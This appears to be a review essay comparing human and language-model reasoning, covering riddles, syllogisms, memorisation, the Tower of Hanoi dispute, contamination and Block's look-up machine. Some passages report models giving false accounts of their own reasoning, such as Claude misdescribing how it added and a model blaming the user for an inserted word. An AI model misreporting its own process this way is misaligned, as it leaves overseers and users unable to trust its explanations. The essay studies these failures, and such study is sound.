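| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Nearly all of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick when there wasn't one, while people most often got the genuine riddles wrong by taking them literally.

This difference in behaviour is real, but it may not be one of kind. The Moses question fools people because they know the story of the Ark. Fascendini and colleagues left out answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so they compared models that had often memorised the originals with people who hadn't. People who knew the riddle about the horse called Friday by heart might well make the same mistake as the models, but the study didn't test them. The models also answered without the extended reasoning that many of them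 can use, while people could take as long as they liked.

The error isn't inherent to language models either. Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally. The other eight models kept looking for tricks in more than a third of them, which is good evidence that they rely too much on how a question looks.

### When content sways reasoning

In logic, whether a conclusion follows depends only on the form of the argument. A critic might therefore say that a model isn't really reasoning if its answers depend on what the argument is about.

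The psychologist Peter Wason devised a test of this in people. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over the D and the 7, because a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule. Most people choose the D, but many more choose the 3 than the 7. Turning over the 3 can't help, since the rule doesn't say what must be behind a 3.

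People do much better when the same problem is about a bar. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show a beer, a soda, the age 25 and the age 16. Many people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Even academic mathematicians get the abstract version right less than half the time, according to Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*.

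Beliefs also affect how people judge syllogisms. Many people accept this argument: all students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept that all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. The two arguments have the same form, and both are invalid.

Lampinen and colleagues gave new syllogisms and card problems to people and to models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Both groups judged syllogisms more accurately when the logically correct answer was also believable, and both tended to do better on realistic card problems than on arbitrary ones. But in the journal version of the study, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) reported that people did much worse than large models on the card problems and made different errors.

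Newer models show less of this effect. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% when logic and belief agreed and 99.2% when they conflicted, and three other models had gaps under two percentage points. The largest gap was 47 points, for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

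That large gap may have little to do with belief. In this set of problems, most of the arguments where logic and belief agreed were invalid, and most of those where they conflicted were valid. Based on Poddar and colleagues' totals, a model that rejected every argument, whatever its content, would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. The results for the best models are more informative, because rejecting most arguments can't produce near-perfect scores on both groups.

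If being swayed by content rules out logical reasoning, then most people, including many mathematicians, don't reason logically. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have a better claim to reason logically than those people do. Few critics would accept that, so they should drop the argument and instead report how often a particular model makes mistakes, and on which problems.

### Relying on memory

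Hussain and colleagues find three gaps in the complaint that a model only reproduces what it learned in training. Critics often give no evidence of how far the model relied on memory. They don't explain why using memory should be incompatible with thinking. They also overlook how much people rely on memory in tasks that are supposed to require reasoning.

Lin notes that language models sometimes reproduce famous passages and boilerplate word for word, but says that most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. The riddle study provides evidence of memorisation that critics often leave out. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and those that remembered more riddles also solved more of them. A model that had memorised a particular riddle was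 more likely to answer it correctly, but less likely to answer the altered version correctly. The models therefore seem to have relied partly on memory for answers that looked like reasoning.

We treat people the same way when we know that they have seen a question before. If a friend has already heard the riddle about the cowboy, her correct answer doesn't show whether she is good at riddles, so we would ask her another one. The complaint therefore applies to both people and models. It is a reason to disregard an answer that came from memory, but not to conclude that whoever gave it can't reason.

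Much human skill also depends on memory. An accountant remembers what 7 × 8 is instead of working it out, but she can still do arithmetic, because she can combine the facts she remembers to solve problems she has never seen.

### Wrong accounts of one's own reasoning

When Claude added 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, but said it had carried the 1. A critic could argue that a system that misdescribes its own reasoning wasn't reasoning at all.

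People, like language models, misdescribe the causes of their own behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, reports a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who had only read about experiments like this often gave the same explanations as the participants. They concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with common-sense theories about what usually causes it.

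In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand the person the rejected photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. Some justified their choice by pointing to details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

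The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) comes close to repeating this experiment on language models. While a model is answering a question, a program secretly replaces each "the" in its answer with an unrelated word, and the model continues from the altered text. When "rowboat" appeared in Qwen2.5-72B's answer about the number of days in a week, the model apologised for the mistake and explained what it had meant to say. Another model blamed the user's question. These are single examples, and they differ from choice blindness because both models noticed that something was wrong, but each gave a false explanation of the error.

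Claude's account of its sum resembles the shoppers' explanations, since carrying the 1 is how people usually say they add. One difference is that a person who adds on paper and says she carried the 1 is usually right. But if you ask how she knew that 6 and 9 make 15, she may only be able to say that she just knew. People can often report the steps they write down or say to themselves, but not the processes that produce each step.

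People and language models can both have an ability and explain it wrongly. Shoppers who were wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings still chose one, and Claude still added the numbers, though it was wrong about how. But a false explanation isn't good evidence of how the answer came about, whether it comes from a shopper or from Claude.

### Can a shared word hide different faults?

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue in a *Nature* commentary that hallucination doesn't disqualify a system from general intelligence, because people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous blog post about the commentary, objects that this reply uses "hallucination" in two senses. She says a model simply picks the wrong statistical correlate, so it can make mistakes completely unlike ours.

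She is right that the shared word proves very little. The word lists produced false memories in people 70% of the time but almost never in the larger models. Similar errors can also have different causes. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi think that the effect of content on human reasoning is best explained by the theory that people have two kinds of thinking, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate. They found that language models' internal representations of "valid" and "plausible" are closely aligned, which suggests that models may mix up the two.

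How much this matters depends on what the comparison is meant to prove. An enthusiast who argues that models must remember as people do, because both hallucinate, has no answer to Freschi. But if a critic claims that anything that confidently asserts falsehoods cannot have knowledge, people are a counterexample, whatever causes their errors.

The critic can instead argue from the cause of the error, but he would have to show that this cause is incompatible with knowledge. Saying "it picked the wrong correlate" doesn't show that, since someone who wrongly remembers seeing "sleep" on the list also picked a word because of its associations.

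Another commenter on Daily Nous makes the more promising argument that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out, whereas a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. Knowing the limits of one's own knowledge is a specific ability, and we can test it by asking people and models how confident they are in each answer and checking whether the doubtful answers are wrong more often. "Completely unpredictable" is too strong, since McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted which messages would be harder for GPT-4 to decode. But if a particular model turned out to be much worse than people at judging its own answers, that would be a real difference, and it would matter to anybody relying on the model.

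### The amount of training data

Models need far more text than children do. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text. Some models are trained on ten trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much.

A fair comparison would also include what children see, hear and touch, and the fact that evolution has given them a brain that is ready to learn. Even so, models learn from vastly more language than children do, which is strong evidence against the claim that models learn it as efficiently.

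The amount of data a model needs has much less to do with what it can do once it has learned. Chen and his co-authors point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took only a year. Freschi replies that the gap shows a difference in method, because a baby recognises a pattern while a model relies on the amount of data. That may be so, but needing many examples doesn't prove that a system missed the pattern. A pupil who is slow to understand long division can still divide new numbers once she does, so we test her understanding by giving her sums she hasn't seen before.

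The amount of data a model is trained on affects how we should interpret its success. A model trained on so much text is more likely to have seen a question before, so its good scores need more checking for contamination. The amount of data also gives us reason to doubt that a model will do well in a field where little text exists.

Learning a new task after training is a separate ability, and it can take very few examples. Hagendorff and colleagues gave GPT-3 puzzles such as this one: a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, so when was the cave half full? The correct answer is day 59, but GPT-3's usual answer was day 30. Its accuracy on these puzzles rose from 12% to 92% when the prompt included seven solved examples, though it may only have learned to subtract one.

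### Parameters that stay fixed

GPT-3 learned to solve the bat puzzles from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Once the examples were removed, it would have returned to its old answers. A person who had worked through the same puzzles might still remember the trick a week later.

Fixed parameters limit a model's ability to build up skill and knowledge over its lifetime. An apprentice improves over months on the job, while a model with fixed parameters starts its thousandth job with the same parameters as its first. A product can partly make up for this by saving notes, but only if the notes contain the right information and the product retrieves them when they are relevant.

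Models can learn within a conversation without changing their parameters, but they haven't always been good at it. De Langis and colleagues tested their six models on a card-sorting task in which the player uses feedback of "right" or "wrong" to work out a hidden rule that changes every so often. People typically work out a new rule in about two tries and get 70–80% of the cards right. The models got 27–44% right and didn't improve as they received more feedback on the same rule, which shows that a model can have feedback in its input without learning from it. These were 2024 models answering without step-by-step reasoning, so we can't conclude much about current models from these results.

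A long input can also reduce a model's accuracy. In the test with objects and locations, Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 91% at the start to 67% at the end, as earlier questions accumulated in its input.

None of this is relevant to whether a model can follow a proof or add two numbers in its input. Those tasks need information to last only minutes, and the input can hold it that long.

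### The lack of a body

Chen and his co-authors think that critics demand a body only when judging AI. They say we would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and spoke to us by radio. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

Will Conner objects to the Hawking example on Daily Nous, pointing out that Hawking did have a body. He could see and hear, and he had grown up walking and handling objects. His case shows that a person can keep thinking after losing most of his ability to move, but not that a mind could develop without ever having had a body. The alien is a better example, but it is imaginary, and some critics would deny that such a being is possible.

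Conner also explains that people think a body matters because they believe general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not because they think flesh is special. If that is the requirement, a robot could meet it, and a program that runs code and corrects its mistakes could meet it to some extent. The critic should then ask whether a given system gets feedback and uses it well.

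Daniel Story, another commenter, notices an inconsistency in the commentary. It first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do, but later calls it anthropocentric to count tasks that involve movement. A model that can't catch a ball or find its way across a dark room lacks human abilities that may count under that definition.

A language model's lack of a body clearly matters for physical skills. It also matters for knowledge that people get through their senses, such as what cinnamon smells like, although a model can learn a good deal about cinnamon from what people have written. Whether it rules out pain or hunger depends on unsettled theories of feeling. It is hard to see how it could matter for judging a syllogism, since a person can do that while lying still with her eyes closed.

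## When does a machine's failure show that it lacks a capacity?

Some machine errors look nothing like human ones. Image classifiers have labelled an overturned school bus a "snowplow" and a pattern of black, white and grey bars a "crossword puzzle". Programs that easily solve college mathematics problems have failed to add up seven ones. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, collects such cases because many researchers take them as evidence that machines don't see or calculate as we do.

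Firestone, a psychologist, thinks that researchers are often too quick to conclude that a machine lacks a capacity because it fails a test, and he compares machines with babies and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about what will happen to them. They may do this because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they don't know that unsupported objects fall. Psychologists therefore gave them a test that only required looking. Babies stared longer at an object that floated in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating object surprised them.

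Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up near people don't learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is better evidence of a missing ability than an ordinary chimpanzee's silence, because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

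The same approach helps explain the "crossword puzzle" label. The classifier had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it couldn't answer "some bars on a swirling background". Zhou and Firestone showed people images like this and made them choose from the same kind of list, with options such as "bagel" and "starfish". People picked the machine's label more often than chance. This suggests that the list caused some of the strangeness of the machine's answer, though it doesn't prove that people saw the image as the machine did.

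### Comparing machines with real people

A machine can also look worse than it is because critics overestimate people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this "anthropofabulation", which combines a human-centred definition of a capacity with an exaggerated view of how well people perform. Critics then compare the machine with an imaginary person who reasons without emotion, knows exactly why she believes things, and needs no help from her surroundings.

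Buckner cites research comparing children with chimpanzees. In some comparisons, the children sat on a caregiver's lap while the chimpanzees dealt with a stranger from behind Plexiglas. In others, the children worked with familiar objects and the chimpanzees with unfamiliar ones. Researchers who assumed that human ability doesn't depend on such conditions had little reason to notice these differences.

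Buckner finds a similar problem in the claim that neural networks don't do "real" learning. Some critics say that real learners can use formal definitions to justify what they have learned, as a student does when she proves a theorem. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk or talk. Buckner also warns that words such as "real" and "genuine" let critics demand more each time a machine meets their standard.

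The obvious remedy is to give people the same test, but a poor human score doesn't improve the machine's. If people and a machine both fail a fair test, both may lack the capacity.

### What can hide an ability?

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a language model fail at something it is able to do.

**Task demands** are things a test requires besides the capacity it is supposed to measure. For example, a model receives the word "strawberry" as a few tokens, so to count the r's it has to recall the spelling as well as count. A tester can ask it to write each letter on a separate line and number the r's. If the model then gets the right total, its original mistake didn't show that it couldn't count. If the total is still wrong, the tokens are no longer a good explanation for the mistake.

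**Limits on computation at test time** matter because a model can do only so much work before it writes its next token. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who can't solve a problem in her head but solves it immediately with pen and paper.

They also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing many times without writing anything. Its task was to complete a sentence about someone putting glow sticks in jars who had to buy larger jars because "the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds. The parameters and the question were the same each time.

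**Interference** happens when a network has learned a good method but another process disrupts it. Researchers have studied this in small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The networks memorised the sums in their training data and also developed a general method. At first, the memorised answers disrupted their performance on new sums, and the networks did well only after later training removed those answers. A tester who looked only at the scores before then would have missed the general method.

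### Could these factors excuse any failure?

A machine's defenders have so many possible excuses that they could explain away any failure, much as believers in psychic powers blame a failed demonstration on the presence of sceptics.

An excuse deserves to be taken seriously if it meets three conditions:

1. Its defenders name the factor before they run the test that removes it.
2. Removing the factor restores the performance.
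3. People get the same allowance.

The first condition stops a defender from trying fifty prompts, reporting the best result and inventing a reason afterwards. The second means that a test could show the excuse is wrong. The tester has to remove the obstacle without doing the work for the model, since giving away the answer would "restore" any model's performance. The third condition applies the consistency standard. If we forgive a person for losing her place in a long calculation, we can't treat the same slip as proof that a machine doesn't understand arithmetic.

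When an excuse fails the second condition, it becomes more likely that the capacity is missing, as it did when Nim was taught sign language. Some other obstacle may still be responsible for the failure, but the defender then has to say what it is and test that too.

### Nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although the plural "cabinets" comes just before it. The clause about the man is nested inside a sentence about the keys. Linguists are interested in nesting because it lets people build sentences of unlimited length from a few rules.

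In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested eight language models on sentences like this. The models were almost perfect when the inner clause was short, as in "the man holds". When the researchers added three words, such as "near the cabinets", the models did worse than chance, so the extra noun was systematically misleading them. People did better on the difficult sentences, and the researchers concluded that the models' grasp of grammar was more brittle than people's.

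Andrew Lampinen replied in 2023 that the people and the models had not taken the same test. As Millière and Rathkopf explain, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, which was still less preparation than the people had. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

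This excuse meets all three conditions. Lampinen identified the missing preparation, supplied it, and found that performance improved. The people had already received such preparation. His examples probably revealed what the models already knew, since a few sentences are very little to learn English agreement from. The worry that the examples taught the grammar instead applies even more to the people, who had more training.

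Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews a growing number of experiments which also suggest that models can learn the grammar of how phrases fit inside other phrases. Some of those models learned from no more text than a child might plausibly encounter.

### Asking for a judgement and reading probabilities

A researcher can find out whether a model distinguishes good grammar from bad in two ways. She can ask it which sentence is better, or she can measure the probability it gives to each sentence. The probability of a sentence comes from the probabilities of its tokens:

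ln P(sentence) = ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2, given token 1) + …

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank give the example of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "has" a probability of 0.02 after "Every child" and "have" a probability of 0.0002. Both are low because many other words could come next. But if "studied" is equally likely after either verb, the model gives the grammatical sentence a hundred times the probability of the ungrammatical one.

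To answer which sentence is better, the model also has to understand the question, compare the two sentences and connect its preference to the answer "1" or "2". People can have the same difficulty. A young child may always say "two mice" but not know how to answer if you ask whether "two mouses" is grammatical.

Hu and Frank found that the two methods gave different results, and that models often scored better when their probabilities were measured. They found similar gaps in tests of analogies, word prediction and reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. The gaps were largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data, so this excuse is more plausible for a small model than for a large current one.

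The difference between the methods is central to a dispute that began in 2023. Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three OpenAI models from 2022 whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models tended to answer yes, even when the sentence was ungrammatical, and the researchers concluded that the models failed to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

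A model can be biased toward answering "yes" and still distinguish good sentences from bad ones. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for a good sentence and 0.7 for a bad one. A tester who records only the more probable answer will see "yes" both times and miss the difference.

In 2024, Hu and other colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to matched good and bad sentences from the same study. The models were highly accurate overall. The main exception was sentences with clauses nested in the middle, which people also found very hard. The probabilities also reflected finer differences in how acceptable people found the sentences.

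Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied that this judged people and machines by different standards, because the people had answered questions. They have a point. A fairer comparison would also let people choose between the two sentences in each pair instead of judging them one at a time. Still, Hu and colleagues' result is good evidence that the models were sensitive to grammar, and the original result is good evidence that they were bad at reporting it, which would matter to someone who wanted a model to check an essay.

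### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people say "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward by one. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that a language model could match or beat the average person on puzzles like this.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested whether the model depended on having seen the ordinary alphabet so often. They gave people and models similar puzzles that used an alphabet in a new order, written out in the question. People still did well, but the models got much worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

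Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires counting. To move forward by one in an unfamiliar order, you have to find the letter's position and then the letter after it, and language models were bad at keeping track of positions. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it did about as well as people. Millière and Rathkopf add that people must keep track of positions too, but may find it easier because they can look back at the alphabet.

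Lewis and Mitchell had anticipated part of this reply. They had tested whether models could name the letter before or after a given letter in a shuffled alphabet. The models mostly could, so they weren't simply unable to follow the new order, although solving a puzzle takes several such steps in a row.

The excuse meets the first two conditions fairly well. The third is harder to judge, because the people didn't have a computer but may not have needed one. Much depends on what the code did. If it only looked up positions, GPT-4 still had to work out how the letters were related. The result therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 could solve these analogies with code, but doesn't show that it could solve them by itself.

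All the models in these disputes about grammar and analogies are now well out of date. Many newer models routinely reason step by step or run code, which removes some of the obstacles. Measuring their performance on these tasks would require new tests, with sentences and alphabets that were not in their training data.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The most widely reported of these disputes began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps.

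One of these was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks. But the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to almost zero. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution as an explicit algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general reasoning abilities beyond a certain level of complexity.

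### Impossible puzzles and output limits

Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days. He credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

His objection to another of Apple's puzzles was clearly right. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Apple's boat held three people in the larger versions, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. Apple had still marked the models down for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues later limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They added that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

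Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The number of people is therefore a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

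Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers to the Tower of Hanoi. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks take roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, while Apple's limit was 64,000. This could explain failures with 13 disks but not with eight. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models had chosen to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long.

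Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models usually made a wrong move long before the end. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. A model that was only saving space would have stopped or summarised the rest, so this is good evidence against Lawsen's explanation.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each new prompt continuing from the position it had reached. It still struggled at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that the models tested on the puzzle never cut their answers short. The output-limit explanation therefore fails the second condition, at least for puzzles of this size.

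Lawsen had more success when he asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Several models did this with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. They compare their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it instantly. Lawsen's result suggests that the models could state the procedure, which is a different ability from following it for hundreds of moves.

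### Small errors that add up

Another explanation is that the models understood the procedure but made occasional slips. One slip makes the whole answer wrong, and a slip is more likely in a longer answer.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested this idea on 2025 models. They asked the models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle and told them exactly how to work out each move. They also labelled the disks in a random order so that a memorised solution would not help. The models did not need to search for a solution, but their accuracy still collapsed as c increased.

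Raju and Netrapalli attribute the collapse to small errors in attention, the process by which a model picks out the earlier tokens it needs. A model may give a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and when there are many similar tokens these errors can add up instead of cancelling out. Their formula for accuracy uses the length of the task (c), a noise rate (r) and the number of directions in which the model might plausibly go wrong (q). When q is 2, it simplifies to:

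accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

Here is what this gives if r is 0.0001, a value chosen for illustration, and c is the number of moves in a complete solution:

| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1% |

The noise rate is the same in every row, so a model's accuracy can fall sharply between six and eight disks without any sudden change in how the model works.

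Shojaee and colleagues had considered a related explanation, that the collapse came from randomness in how programs pick each token. They made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but not Raju and Netrapalli's explanation, because the errors they describe arise inside the network before it chooses a token.

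Their formula fitted the results well on most of the eight tasks they tried. It failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made the model follow one method, the formula fitted again. A good fit can't prove that attention is the cause, since other kinds of error might produce a similar curve.

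An intervention gives better evidence. If models lose track of the relevant tokens, labelling the tokens should help. Raju and Netrapalli tested this on multiplication by having the model rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 352 becomes 3x² + 5x + 2 and each digit is labelled with its place. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. So for multiplication, this excuse meets the first two conditions.

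Something similar has worked for the Tower of Hanoi. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits the puzzle into single moves and has models vote on each one, so one model's error rarely matters. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. The credit belongs to the whole system, because its designers divided up the work, but a model that couldn't apply the rules at all would have been useless in it.

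The third condition is still unresolved, because Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people on the puzzles. Many people would probably make mistakes if they had to dictate 255 moves from memory. Real disks would make the task easier by letting them see the current position. A fair comparison would show the current position to both people and models, or to neither.

Apple's results are good evidence that early 2025 models couldn't reliably carry out hundreds of dependent steps in one attempt. That is a serious weakness in a system people want to trust with long tasks. The results are much weaker evidence that the models couldn't reason, because a solver who understands the rules but occasionally loses her place would also do well with five disks and fail with ten.

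### How newer models do

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, all six solved the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro also did much better than the others on the river-crossing puzzle. Across all the puzzles, GPT-5 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures may understate what the best ones can do now.

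Utsho and colleagues argue that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were really reasoning, and that a sudden collapse suggests shallow tricks. Their own analysis of the Tower of Hanoi undermines this argument. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is roughly p raised to the power of the number of moves. A model that is right 99% of the time would then solve five disks in 73% of attempts but eight disks in only 8%. We should therefore expect a steep fall in accuracy even from a solver that understands the rules and makes occasional slips.

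Their scoring also adds a task demand. An answer in the wrong format counts as a failure, even if the moves are correct. This may matter for sudoku, where the models had to write the grid as a string of 81 characters. Only two of the six models solved the easiest level, and none solved a harder one. A tester could check whether the format was the problem by also accepting an ordinary grid. If the models still failed, the string format would not explain their failure.

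### A failure that survives the excuses

Firestone describes a failure that is harder to explain away. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to answer simple questions about pairs of shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching or one was inside the other. But they stayed at or near chance on judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial.

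The usual alternative explanations for the networks' failure don't seem to apply. The networks and the people chose between the same two answers, so a strange list of labels can't be the problem. The researchers also ruled out blurred vision. And the networks had been trained on this task, so they had more preparation than most people would need.

Firestone therefore takes the failure as a sign of a deep difference between these networks and human vision. The networks in the study were convolutional networks, in which information flows only from input to output. The result is good evidence that networks of this type had trouble learning what "same" means from that training, but a network with a different design might still learn it.

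## When does a machine's success show that it has a capacity?

A good score can mislead as easily as a bad one. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see anyone who knew the answer. Questioners moved their heads slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop when he saw the movement.

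A language model can also give right answers without the capacity that a test is supposed to measure. Its training data may have included the questions, a problem called contamination. Like Hans, it may rely on a shortcut, a feature of the situation that happens to go with the right answer. In the extreme case, it might look up everything it says.

### Contamination

Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where test questions end up in papers, datasets and forum posts. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 questions in a test and would get half of the others right. It scores 65%, but it would score only 50% on new questions.

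Outsiders can rarely check directly whether a model's training data included the test questions, because most developers don't publish that data. Trott, Taylor and colleagues say in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) that such contamination is virtually impossible to detect in closed models. Researchers therefore write new questions, an approach Grzankowski and colleagues call the gold standard.

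If a model does worse on new test items than on published ones, it may have memorised the published ones, or the new ones may be harder. Giving both sets to people helps separate these explanations. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, did this with a test of understanding hints. LLaMA2-70B did better on the new items than on the published ones, and so did people, so the new items were probably easier.

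### Block's look-up machine

Blockhead, an imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored replies, is the extreme case of memorisation. Block (1981) designed it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* as a counterexample to the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. This definition demands more than passing Turing's game once, because the machine must also be able to reply sensibly to any remark the judge could have made but didn't.

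Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that anyone could type in an hour, and keep those in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. The machine satisfies the definition, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the credit for any clever pun it makes belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

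Block concludes that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one is intelligent. If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's unintelligent machine, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

People can echo someone else's intelligence too. Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays chess.

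Block's argument proves less about real machines than it may seem to. He considers the objection that the table would be impossibly large. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Block's imagined machine converses by looking up whole conversations in a table, which would need far more entries than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence. But somebody judging an actual computer can rule out a table that size. A machine that converses sensibly for an hour about anything the judge brings up must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

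Variety in a machine's successes is therefore good evidence that it isn't just looking up stored answers. Descartes had a similar thought in the seventeenth century, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. He accepted that a machine might utter particular words in response to particular stimuli, but thought that only reason could explain using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances.

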